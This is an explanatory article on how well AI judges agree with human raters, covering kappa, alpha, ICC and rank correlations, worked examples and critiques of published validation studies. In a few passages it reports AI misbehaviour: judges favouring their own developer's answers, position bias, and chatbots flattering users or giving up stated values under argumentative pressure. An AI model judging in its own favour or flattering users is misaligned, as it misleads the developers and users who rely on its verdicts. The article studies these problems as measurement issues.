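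An expert needed 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, at an estimated cost of $86. To offer a cheaper option, OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5 and tested it on 220 public tasks. The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. With H as the expert's score and G as the grader's, agreement is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - |H - G|\right]$$

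If the expert prefers the AI's work and the grader calls a tie, the grader gets half credit for agreement. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on average, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The researchers describe the grader as only 5% below human experts. But a coin flip would score 50% on this measure, so the grader beat chance by 15.7 points, while the experts beat it by 20.8. The grader's margin over chance was therefore about three-quarters of a second expert's.

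The average again includes easy comparisons. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weaker models. Experts could more easily tell these models' work from a professional's and seldom preferred it. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the study, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. As models approach the experts' level, the grader has to make finer distinctions. The grader also agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models, which the researchers linked to evidence that models favour their own answers.

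The agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often failed on them or seemed likely to grade them unreliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, and processed sounds other than speech poorly. A professional could have handled most of these tasks with ordinary office equipment. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the automated grader "a full substitute" for it.

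### A typical check in 2026

Most research groups can't afford to run a voting website or hire hundreds of professionals, so they usually have a few people label a small sample and compare the judge's labels with theirs. For example, *EUDAIMONIA*, first released in May 2026, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, such as by flattering users or claiming human experiences. On the 90 validation cases, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people.

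These figures are pooled; the judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, and each annotator had labelled only 30 cases. The annotators also belonged to the research group, so they may have interpreted the rules more similarly than outsiders would. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. This is a sensible way to write instructions, but it makes agreement with colleagues a weaker test than agreement with outsiders.

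The group later ran a second check with 180 new cases, 20 for each of nine rules. Overall kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people, against 0.73 between people. Agreement varied widely by rule. When the chatbot invented a human life for itself, the judge agreed with people 97.5% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with each other. On flattery, people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70%. These percentages are rough with 20 cases per rule, but the gap on flattery is large.

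GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on flattery, each agreeing with people 65% of the time. Yet when all three judges rated the full set of chatbot answers, flattery was among the rules where they agreed most with one another, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.82. The judges seem to apply a similar standard for excessive praise, which differs from people's. A developer who checked one judge against another would find high agreement and could easily miss that difference.

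Changing the judge barely affected the ranking of chatbots. Correlations between the judges' rankings were at least 0.96, and all three judges found the fewest violations in Grok 4.7 and the most in Grok 3. The violation rates changed much more. GPT-5.4 reported higher rates than Claude Opus 4.6 for every chatbot, by 2.1 to 12.8 points. On the rule against tactics that prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79.3% of answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. The researchers therefore advise against comparing rates from different judges.

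The same caution applies whenever readers take an AI judge's percentage at face value. Anthropic used its own models as the raters for its R&D Automation Index, a September 2026 estimate of how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. A stricter or more lenient judge might have produced a noticeably different share from the same work.

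## What does an agreement figure measure?

Suppose a person and an AI judge label the same 1,000 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each calls 950 answers acceptable, and their labels match in 950 cases. Because both give out each label the same number of times, the 50 disagreements must split evenly, and that fixes all the counts:

| | Person: acceptable | Person: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
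| Judge: acceptable | 925 | 25 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 25 | 25 |

Raw agreement measures how often a developer would get the same label after replacing the person with the judge. It is a poor measure of the judge's skill when one label is rare. If the person finds 50 of 1,000 answers unacceptable, the judge can miss 25 of those 50 and still agree with the person on 95% of the answers. A judge that approved all 1,000 answers without reading them would also match the person 95% of the time.

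### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with what luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. In the example, both would by chance say "acceptable" in 0.95 × 0.95 of cases and "unacceptable" in 0.05 × 0.05, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is then 0.045 divided by 0.095, or about 0.47. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the judge is slightly less than halfway between the two. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of exactly 0. *Rating Roulette* points out that, with these label frequencies, two raters who agreed on 90% of cases would be doing worse than chance.

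Kappa can also be very low for raters who rarely disagree. If two raters both choose "acceptable" for 49 of 50 answers and differ on the last, their raw agreement is 98% and their kappa is 0. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out of its validation results for this reason and reported raw agreement with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two measures that skewed labels affect less. PABAK assumes that chance would divide the labels evenly, so with two labels it equals 2p_o − 1. The judge in the first example and the judge that approves everything both score 0.90 on this measure.

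A kappa near zero in such a case mostly means the validation set has too few unacceptable answers to show whether the judge can recognise one. Switching to another statistic doesn't solve that. The developer needs to add more unacceptable answers and report what share of them the judge catches.

### Scores and near misses

Cohen's kappa in its basic form treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for scores. A judge that gives 4 where a person gives 5 has come closer than one that gives 1. Krippendorff's alpha can take this into account:

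$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned at random. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, so it is well suited to measuring how consistently a whole group applies a standard. For two raters and unordered labels, it is usually close to kappa.

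Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order. Neither changes if the judge is stricter or more lenient than people by a constant amount. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, a judge that marked every exam two points lower than the examiners would correlate perfectly with them but still fail students whom they had passed. *BenGER* therefore also reports the average difference in points and the kappa for pass or fail.

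A developer's choice of statistic can decide which judges look good enough. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human raters. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which compared their kappas with the kappas between human raters.

### Testing 21 judges on three benchmarks

Most published figures for AI judges are raw agreement, often with ties excluded. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges to find out how much these figures overstate agreement. They used 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench, 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer from RewardBench, and 350 items from JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one. The table shows six of the judges.

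| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: raw agreement | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 95.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 94.3% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 94.0% | 0.88 |
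| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 86.8% | 0.72 | 92.0% | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 82.9% | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (answer A, answer B and tie), so they put chance agreement at about a third and conclude that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

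The formula doesn't support this. Rearranging it gives the size of the gap:

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e}{1 - p_e}\,(1 - p_o)$$

With raw agreement of 85% and chance agreement of one third, kappa is 0.775, which is 7.5 points below raw agreement. With two evenly used labels, chance agreement is one half and kappa is 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which with two labels means that both raters choose the same label more than 80% of the time. MT-Bench's labels are far less skewed. The paper also claims, incorrectly, that balanced labels raise chance agreement. They lower it, from 0.905 when two labels are split 95 to 5 to 0.50 when they are split evenly.

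Ties probably explain most of the gap. Norman and colleagues state that their raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called a tie, but they discuss kappa as a measure on all three labels. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%. That is close to the 66% GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included, compared with 85% without them. The two MT-Bench columns therefore seem to describe different sets of cases. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't say which comparisons went into kappa, but the RewardBench results fit it. RewardBench has two evenly used labels and no ties in its human data, so the gap should equal the judge's error rate. The error rate and gap are 4.4 and 5.9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 17.1 and 21.3 points for Qwen 3 8B.

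Norman and colleagues are still right that 85% makes these judges look better than they are. But making kappa the headline figure, as they advise, would not fix this alone. A developer who dropped the ties before calculating kappa would get about 0.70 and would still have left out the cases where people saw no clear winner. The developer would also need to keep the ties in or report how many there were.

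A kappa of 0.48 also doesn't show that the judges are bad at the task. *Rating Roulette* found an alpha of 0.478 between people on the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with two or more human votes. The samples and statistics differ, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to agree with each other on these questions about as weakly as the judges agree with people.

The same rearrangement can also check other claims. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to one label dominating. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 0.51. With two labels, an even split would produce that level of chance agreement, so the explanation only works if the study used more than two labels.

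### Why judges change places between benchmarks

The rankings of the 21 judges also differed greatly across the three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 19th or 20th on JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives the drop as 14 places, one of its tables as 15). Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three.

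Some of this movement in rank means little. On MT-Bench, all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so judges with adjacent ranks differ by less than 0.01 on average. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error on each kappa is about 0.015. The error on the difference between two judges is somewhat smaller because they rated the same answers, but several judges could still swap ranks by chance.

Luck can't explain why Llama's raw agreement fell from 84.1% to 66.4%. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is correct in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A judge can predict which answer people will prefer without being able to solve the problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a kappa of 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench their kappas were 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. A developer who relied on MT-Bench would have seen no progress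 between GPT-4o, from May 2024, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

An agreement figure therefore describes a judge on a particular kind of question and can't be carried over to another. These figures also come from judges whose built-in reasoning was switched off or minimized to make the models comparable. JudgeBench scores in particular might be higher with reasoning on.

### Ranking systems and judging single answers

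Scattered errors about single answers can cancel out in a ranking. Suppose three chatbots each give 100 answers, and people find 80, 60 and 40 of them acceptable. An AI judge mislabels 30% of each chatbot's acceptable answers and 30% of its unacceptable ones.

| Chatbot | Acceptable according to people | Good answers the judge accepts | Bad answers the judge accepts | Acceptable according to the judge |
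|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Y | 60 | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Z | 40 | 28 | 18 | 46 |

The judge ranks the chatbots in the same order as people do, so its rank correlation with them is 1, but its kappa over the 300 answers is only about 0.39. Of the 138 answers it rejects, people would accept 54.

A judge can also agree with people on almost every answer and still rank two chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose people accept 82 of one chatbot's 100 answers and 80 of another's. The judge matches people on everything except five bad answers from the second chatbot, which it accepts because of their style. Its raw agreement is 97.5%, but it counts 85 acceptable answers for the second chatbot and ranks it first. These five errors do more harm to the ranking than 90 errors spread evenly, because they all favor the same chatbot.

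A leaderboard, like training, can tolerate scattered mistakes, but it can't tolerate mistakes that favour particular systems. A published rate, such as the share of answers that break a rule, also has to be accurate in itself, so a judge that is too strict or too lenient distorts it even when it treats every system the same. When a judge decides whether a chatbot may show an answer to a user, each verdict has to be reliable.

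*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested automated judges on a task with little room for opinion. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 judges marked the answers right or wrong using a list of accepted answers. Human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly. The study measured each judge's agreement with the humans using Scott's pi, which resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from both raters' combined label frequencies. One judge, a simple program that looked for an accepted answer anywhere in the response, had a pi of only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, a small language model, had a pi of 0.66 and a correlation of 0.98. Yet some judges with raw agreement above 90% gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score.

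The nine models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were fairly easy to rank. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, warns that adding systems of very different quality raises the rank correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. A correlation across a wide range of quality is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge makes the close comparisons that developers usually need.

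A more recent test found much weaker rankings. For *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges each compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 pairings, and the researchers measured how well the resulting rankings matched human votes. They used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of systems:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

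Nine systems make 36 pairs. Two judges each put two pairs in the wrong order, for a tau of 0.889, and two others each got six wrong, for a tau of 0.667. The fifth got 15 wrong, for a tau of 0.167; random guessing would get about 18 wrong. A majority vote of all five did no better than the best single judges. Two cheap models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, matched people more closely than the two larger Anthropic models did, so price was not a reliable way to choose a judge.

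The researchers then asked whether random mistakes could have produced these rankings. They simulated judges with the same rates of agreement and ties but with disagreements placed at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the range of the simulations. With only nine systems, a developer can't tell from a ranking whether a judge makes scattered mistakes or favours certain companies' models, and has to look at the individual verdicts.

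*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined AI judges that assessed mathematical answers and were often right more than 80% of the time. It found the judges dependable for choosing the better of two models but advised against relying on their individual verdicts, especially in law and health care.

### How the grading scale changes the figure

When a judge gives scores, even the range of the scale affects its agreement with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks. All the raters could use fractions, so in principle they could express the same opinions on any of the scales.

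The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In simplified form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The rater term covers differences in overall strictness, so a judge that always scores two points too low gets a lower ICC, although its ordinary correlation stays the same. The table compares the 12 people's average score with the six models' average.

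| Items | ICC on 0–5 | ICC on 0–10 | ICC on 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, but their evidence for that choice is weaker than their evidence that the scale matters. Its overall lead over 0–100 is small, each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and agreement on chatbot answers was highest on 0–10, the worst scale overall. When the researchers repeated the test with less random variation in the models' outputs, Gemini's agreement was still mostly highest on 0–5, but the order of the scales changed for Llama.

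The differences between rows are much larger than those between scales. A developer who saw only the pooled 0.853 might use the judges for chatbot answers, where agreement was 0.517. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". Pooling very different items increases the variation between items, which raises the ICC even if the judges are no more accurate.

A low ICC doesn't always mean that scores are far apart. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average scores for chatbot answers differed from people's by 8.5% of the scale, compared with 10.2% for sentence similarity. Yet the ICC was far lower for chatbot answers, because their scores varied less and small errors could obscure the differences between them. Averaging over six models raised the ICC. Across all items on the 0–5 scale, single models had ICCs from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o, so someone who deploys one judge should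 expect that judge's ICC rather than the six-model figure.

### How repeated runs change the figure

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Rating Roulette* also measured how consistent three judges were across three identical runs. On MT-Bench, the alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. The judges were more consistent when deciding whether a summary was faithful to its source, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 in the same order.

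An agreement figure from a single run therefore depends partly on chance. Switching off the randomness makes a judge give the same answers every time, but it didn't make any of the three judges more accurate on the summaries. Their scores were 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average of the random runs, too small a difference to conclude that switching it off lowers accuracy.

The judges that Norman and colleagues tested were much more consistent. With temperature, the randomness setting, at zero, 17 judges had alphas between 0.89 and 0.99 across repeated runs on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest bias towards answers based on their position, so its high alpha reflected repeated mistakes as well as repeated correct verdicts.

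Verdicts can vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge at the higher temperature of 1 matched its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while different judges matched each other 76% of the time. Repeated runs can average out the variation within one judge, but not the differences between judges. A developer who switches to a new judge model therefore needs to measure agreement again.

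### What papers leave out

Readers can interpret an agreement figure only if they know how the researchers calculated it, and papers often omit this. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveys 24 papers on AI judges. Eleven mainly used graded scores, and seven used comparisons between answers. The papers differed in how they handled ties, unusable outputs and refusals, and almost none presented its approach as a deliberate choice.

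The effect can be considerable. In one of their worked examples, a person and a judge check 100 answers against a criterion. Each can answer that the criterion is met, that it is unmet, or that there isn't enough information to tell. The same 100 pairs of labels lead to three results:

| Treatment of "not enough information" | Cases counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave these cases out | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
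| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

These figures are all correct, but the 71.4% covers only cases where both raters gave a definite verdict. A judge could raise that figure by not giving verdicts on hard cases, so the number of excluded cases should be reported beside it.

Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against reporting the same result several times. When there are only two labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau in its usual form for tied data are mathematically identical, so a paper that lists all three appears to have more evidence than it does. The warning is sensible, although their survey doesn't identify any of the 24 papers as having made this mistake. The papers that listed several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the numbers differ.

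Their most useful recommendation is to publish the full table of counts, like the one for the 1,000 answers above. Suppose a person rejects 20 of 100 answers, and a judge rejects only ten of those. On another 100 answers, the person rejects ten, and a second judge rejects the same ten plus ten good ones. Both judges have raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.62, although the first accepts half of the bad answers and the second accepts none of them.

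## Are human labels a sound standard to hold a judge to?

Measuring a judge by its agreement with human raters treats every mismatch as the judge's error. But some mismatches must be the raters' errors, because people get tired, hurry through long answers and mistake confident writing for good writing. If most of them are, the judge could be better than the raters, and low agreement is no reason to keep people in the job.

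### Planted errors

The best evidence for this view comes from medicine, where researchers tested reviewers on planted errors. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the methods contained deliberate errors, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients. They caught 27% of them. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California has now given the same test to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96% of the errors, and the weakest model caught more than half. On 58 trials published in 2026, the detection rate reached 99%, so the models probably weren't just remembering a well-known study.

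A developer who treated the reviewers' reports as the correct answers would have rejected the best model, because the model could have matched the average reviewer on at most 31% of the planted errors (the 27% that both caught and the 4% that both missed).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. The models could also draw on guidelines for clinical trials that didn't exist in 2008. The detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a model that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed yet. Even so, the gap is large, and the standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

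Most validation sets have no planted errors, so developers look for indirect signs that a judge is correcting human mistakes. Suppose people get a yes-or-no label right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other may therefore be more accurate than they are. But it may just match the majority preference on questions that have no correct answer. GPT-4's narrow lead over human-human agreement on MT-Bench fits either explanation.

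### What averaging does to disagreement

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several for each item and take the average or the majority vote. Whether this helps depends on why the raters disagreed. They may have made mistakes, they may hold different values, or they may have read the rubric differently.

Averaging works well on independent mistakes. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, meaning its expected correlation with the average from another panel recruited in the same way:

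$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between two single raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, applied the formula to an older collection of 11,075 drawings. Two people's creativity ratings of the same drawings correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84.

A majority vote is less reliable when raters tend to make the same mistakes. If nine people each have an 80% chance of getting a label right, their majority vote is right 98% of the time. If a tempting wrong answer reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that reviewers who see the same AI assessment can repeat each other's mistakes and share blind spots. Human raters who consult the same chatbot before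 labelling would presumably do the same.

Differences in values don't cancel out in the same way, because neither side has made an error. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, and all of them have thought about it. A majority vote of three random raters will label the joke offensive 65% of the time, so the label depends partly on which raters were picked. With 101 raters, the figure rises to about 98%, but this stable label doesn't show that four in ten people disagree with it. Recruiting raters in another country might produce an equally stable label of "not offensive".

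When a rubric allows two readings, averaging the labels mixes answers to two different questions. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies in which people checked generated text for hallucinations and found that definitions and terminology varied substantially. For example, a summary might add a true fact missing from the original article. A rater who takes "hallucination" to mean anything the article doesn't support will mark it, while one who takes it to mean a false statement won't. If raters split evenly, the average is 0.5, which is wrong on both definitions. A clearer rubric would remove the disagreement, but adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of how many people use each definition.

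An agreement figure doesn't show which of these causes led raters to disagree. A developer could ask some raters to label the same items again a week later, since people often correct a slip but tend to keep their values. The developer could also ask raters to explain their labels, which should show whether they were answering the same question.

### How many raters each item needs

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator from real ratings, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They used it to generate results for two AI models, one of them worse by design, and checked whether a statistical test could detect the difference. They varied the number of raters per item from 1 to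 500.

In their account of the work, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the customary one, three or five raters are often too few and that a reliable result often takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well. The right division depends on what they want to measure. To find out whether a model matches the majority vote, they should add items. To find out whether it reproduces the spread of opinion, they should add raters. One measure of spread is total variation:

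$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here p is the share of people who chose each label and q is the share the model gave it. A judge that always calls the joke above offensive matches the majority vote perfectly, but its total variation distance from people's opinions is 0.4 because it gives no weight to the 40% who disagree.

Other work supports this distinction. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. These results are compatible because they concern different goals, and the ranking study had only three ratings per item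 to draw on.

The advice to use more than ten raters may be too low for some purposes. A simulator that draws ratings separately for each item doesn't account for a rater who is strict throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took such habits into account, and for one measure of error the best number of raters on the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100. For toxic comments it rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation had separate groups of raters work on separate batches. These simulated numbers depend on how the researchers modelled people, but they are still far above the two labels per item that *EUDAIMONIA* used to validate its judge.

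### When people barely agree

When there are few raters and the rubric is unclear, a judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other simply because they rarely agree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether chatbots abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. In one example, the chatbot first agrees that avoiding harm is one of its stable values. The user then cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that such a value is only a story told afterwards. GPT-4o judged the chatbot's answers before and after the challenge, scoring the change as 0 if the chatbot held its position, 1 if it partly gave in and 2 if it gave in completely.

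People labelled 152 of these cases, and two people labelled the same 30. The two had a kappa of 0.395 on whether the chatbot had given in at all. The judge's kappa with people on those 30 cases was between 0.405 and 0.469. By the usual benchmark, the judge did slightly better than a person, and it might well have passed a statistical test that compares a judge with a human panel.

Au and Noronha attribute most of the error to ambiguity near the boundary between labels. That is plausible, since only 2.6% of the judge's scores on the full sample differed from the person's by two points. But a judge that is as good as a second rater isn't necessarily good when the two human raters disagreed on 9 of 30 cases. Thirty cases are also too few to support much. A simple approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the human kappa at roughly 0.06 to 0.73, so the raters' agreement may have been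 barely better than chance or quite good. It would have been more useful to define "partly giving in" more precisely and then measure agreement again.

### Rating indeterminacy

A single person can also find two labels reasonable for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the item lacks context or when the rubric leaves a term such as "toxic" partly undefined. Most validation sets use forced choice, where the rater must pick one label anyway. Raters could instead mark every label they find reasonable, and the researchers call those labels a response set.

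Forcing raters to choose one label discards information that later analysis cannot recover. The table shows what raters think of two comments, assuming that those who find both labels reasonable pick one at random when forced to choose.

| Raters' view | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 35% | 20% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 65% | 50% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 30% |
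| Choose "toxic" when forced | 35% | 35% |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 35% | 50% |

The forced choices are identical. Yet a website that hides any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should hide B and leave A up. The researchers express the general relation as

$$\mathbf{o} = F\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

where θ gives the share of raters with each response set, F gives the chance that someone with a certain response set picks each label, and o gives the resulting forced choices. With two labels there are three possible response sets, so o supplies too few numbers to work out θ. The researchers prove that this problem disappears only if the task tells raters what to do when more than one label fits.

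A judge also has to choose between labels it could accept, and it may choose differently from people. Suppose a judge and a person would both rate a comment toxic on one reading of the rubric and harmless on another. If each must give only one label, and the person picks "not toxic" while the judge picks "toxic", this counts as a disagreement even though they rate the comment the same way on each reading.

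Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. They prompted each model ten times per item with forced choice and ten times for a response set. The models differed widely in how often they would accept a label they hadn't picked. When judging whether summaries were fluent, some models would also have accepted "fluent" in about 10% of the cases where they picked the negative label, and others in 53%.

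The researchers then checked whether the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices would also do best at a practical task, such as deciding which comments to hide. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one standard measure, but choosing it added 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The usual procedure didn't always fail, since one common pairing of measures led to the same choice of judge when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

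The researchers never asked people for response sets, which weakens these results. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of values for how often people who picked one label would also have accepted the other, and they took that range from the models. The 30% therefore shows how badly the usual procedure can go wrong under plausible assumptions, but it is unknown how often it goes that wrong. This objection applies less to the fluency result, because there the researchers assumed that people found only their chosen label reasonable, and the problem came entirely from the judges.

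The proposed remedies require little extra work. Developers can add a "maybe" label with clear instructions on when to use it. If they already have forced-choice ratings, they can have people rate a small subset both ways, by picking one label and by marking every reasonable one. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data. However, marking every reasonable label takes people more thought than picking one.

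### What researchers disclose about their raters

To tell whether a set of human labels has these problems, a reader needs to know who the raters were, what instructions they had and how the researchers settled disagreements. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for such details in 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, such as summaries or dialogue. They thought about 15 or 16 of the 20 details on their list would apply to most studies, but the median paper reported seven.

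About half the papers gave the raters' guidelines. About 77% stated how many raters there were, most commonly three. Only 46% reported agreement between raters, and none used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Half of the papers also used AI judges. Studies that used human labels to check a judge were not noticeably better documented than the others.

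Mei and colleagues conclude that poorly documented human evaluation can't serve as a reliable standard for AI judges. But their evidence concerns what papers disclose, and careful researchers may leave out details to save space. The counts are also approximate, because the trained readers who checked the papers reached a kappa of only about 0.5 with the lead researchers on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper reports raters' pay. If trained readers differ that much over what a paper contains, lower agreement on whether a story is engaging would be unsurprising.

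Poor human results can also come from the evaluation method. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) had people evaluate stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes, expecting larger models to write better ones. The standard method recovered less than half of the expected preferences, while an alternative method put the models in order of size. Developers should check whether asking people differently improves their results before concluding that they are worse than an AI judge.

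### AI peer reviews

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University have made an unusually strong claim for AI over human reviewers. They run rapidPeer, which pays academics to review draft papers, and they expected to find a good case for human reviewing. Times Higher Education reported that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had a version of Claude Opus write a review to match each one. GPT-5.5 then judged which review in each pair was better by rapidPeer's criteria, and it picked the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors saw ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

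If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% would be 26 of 30 verdicts, and those verdicts would not be independent because they concern the same ten pairs. The study has not yet passed peer review. King and Worthington also worry that AI reviews could push science towards conventional arguments, an effect that editors wouldn't see when comparing reviews of one paper at a time.

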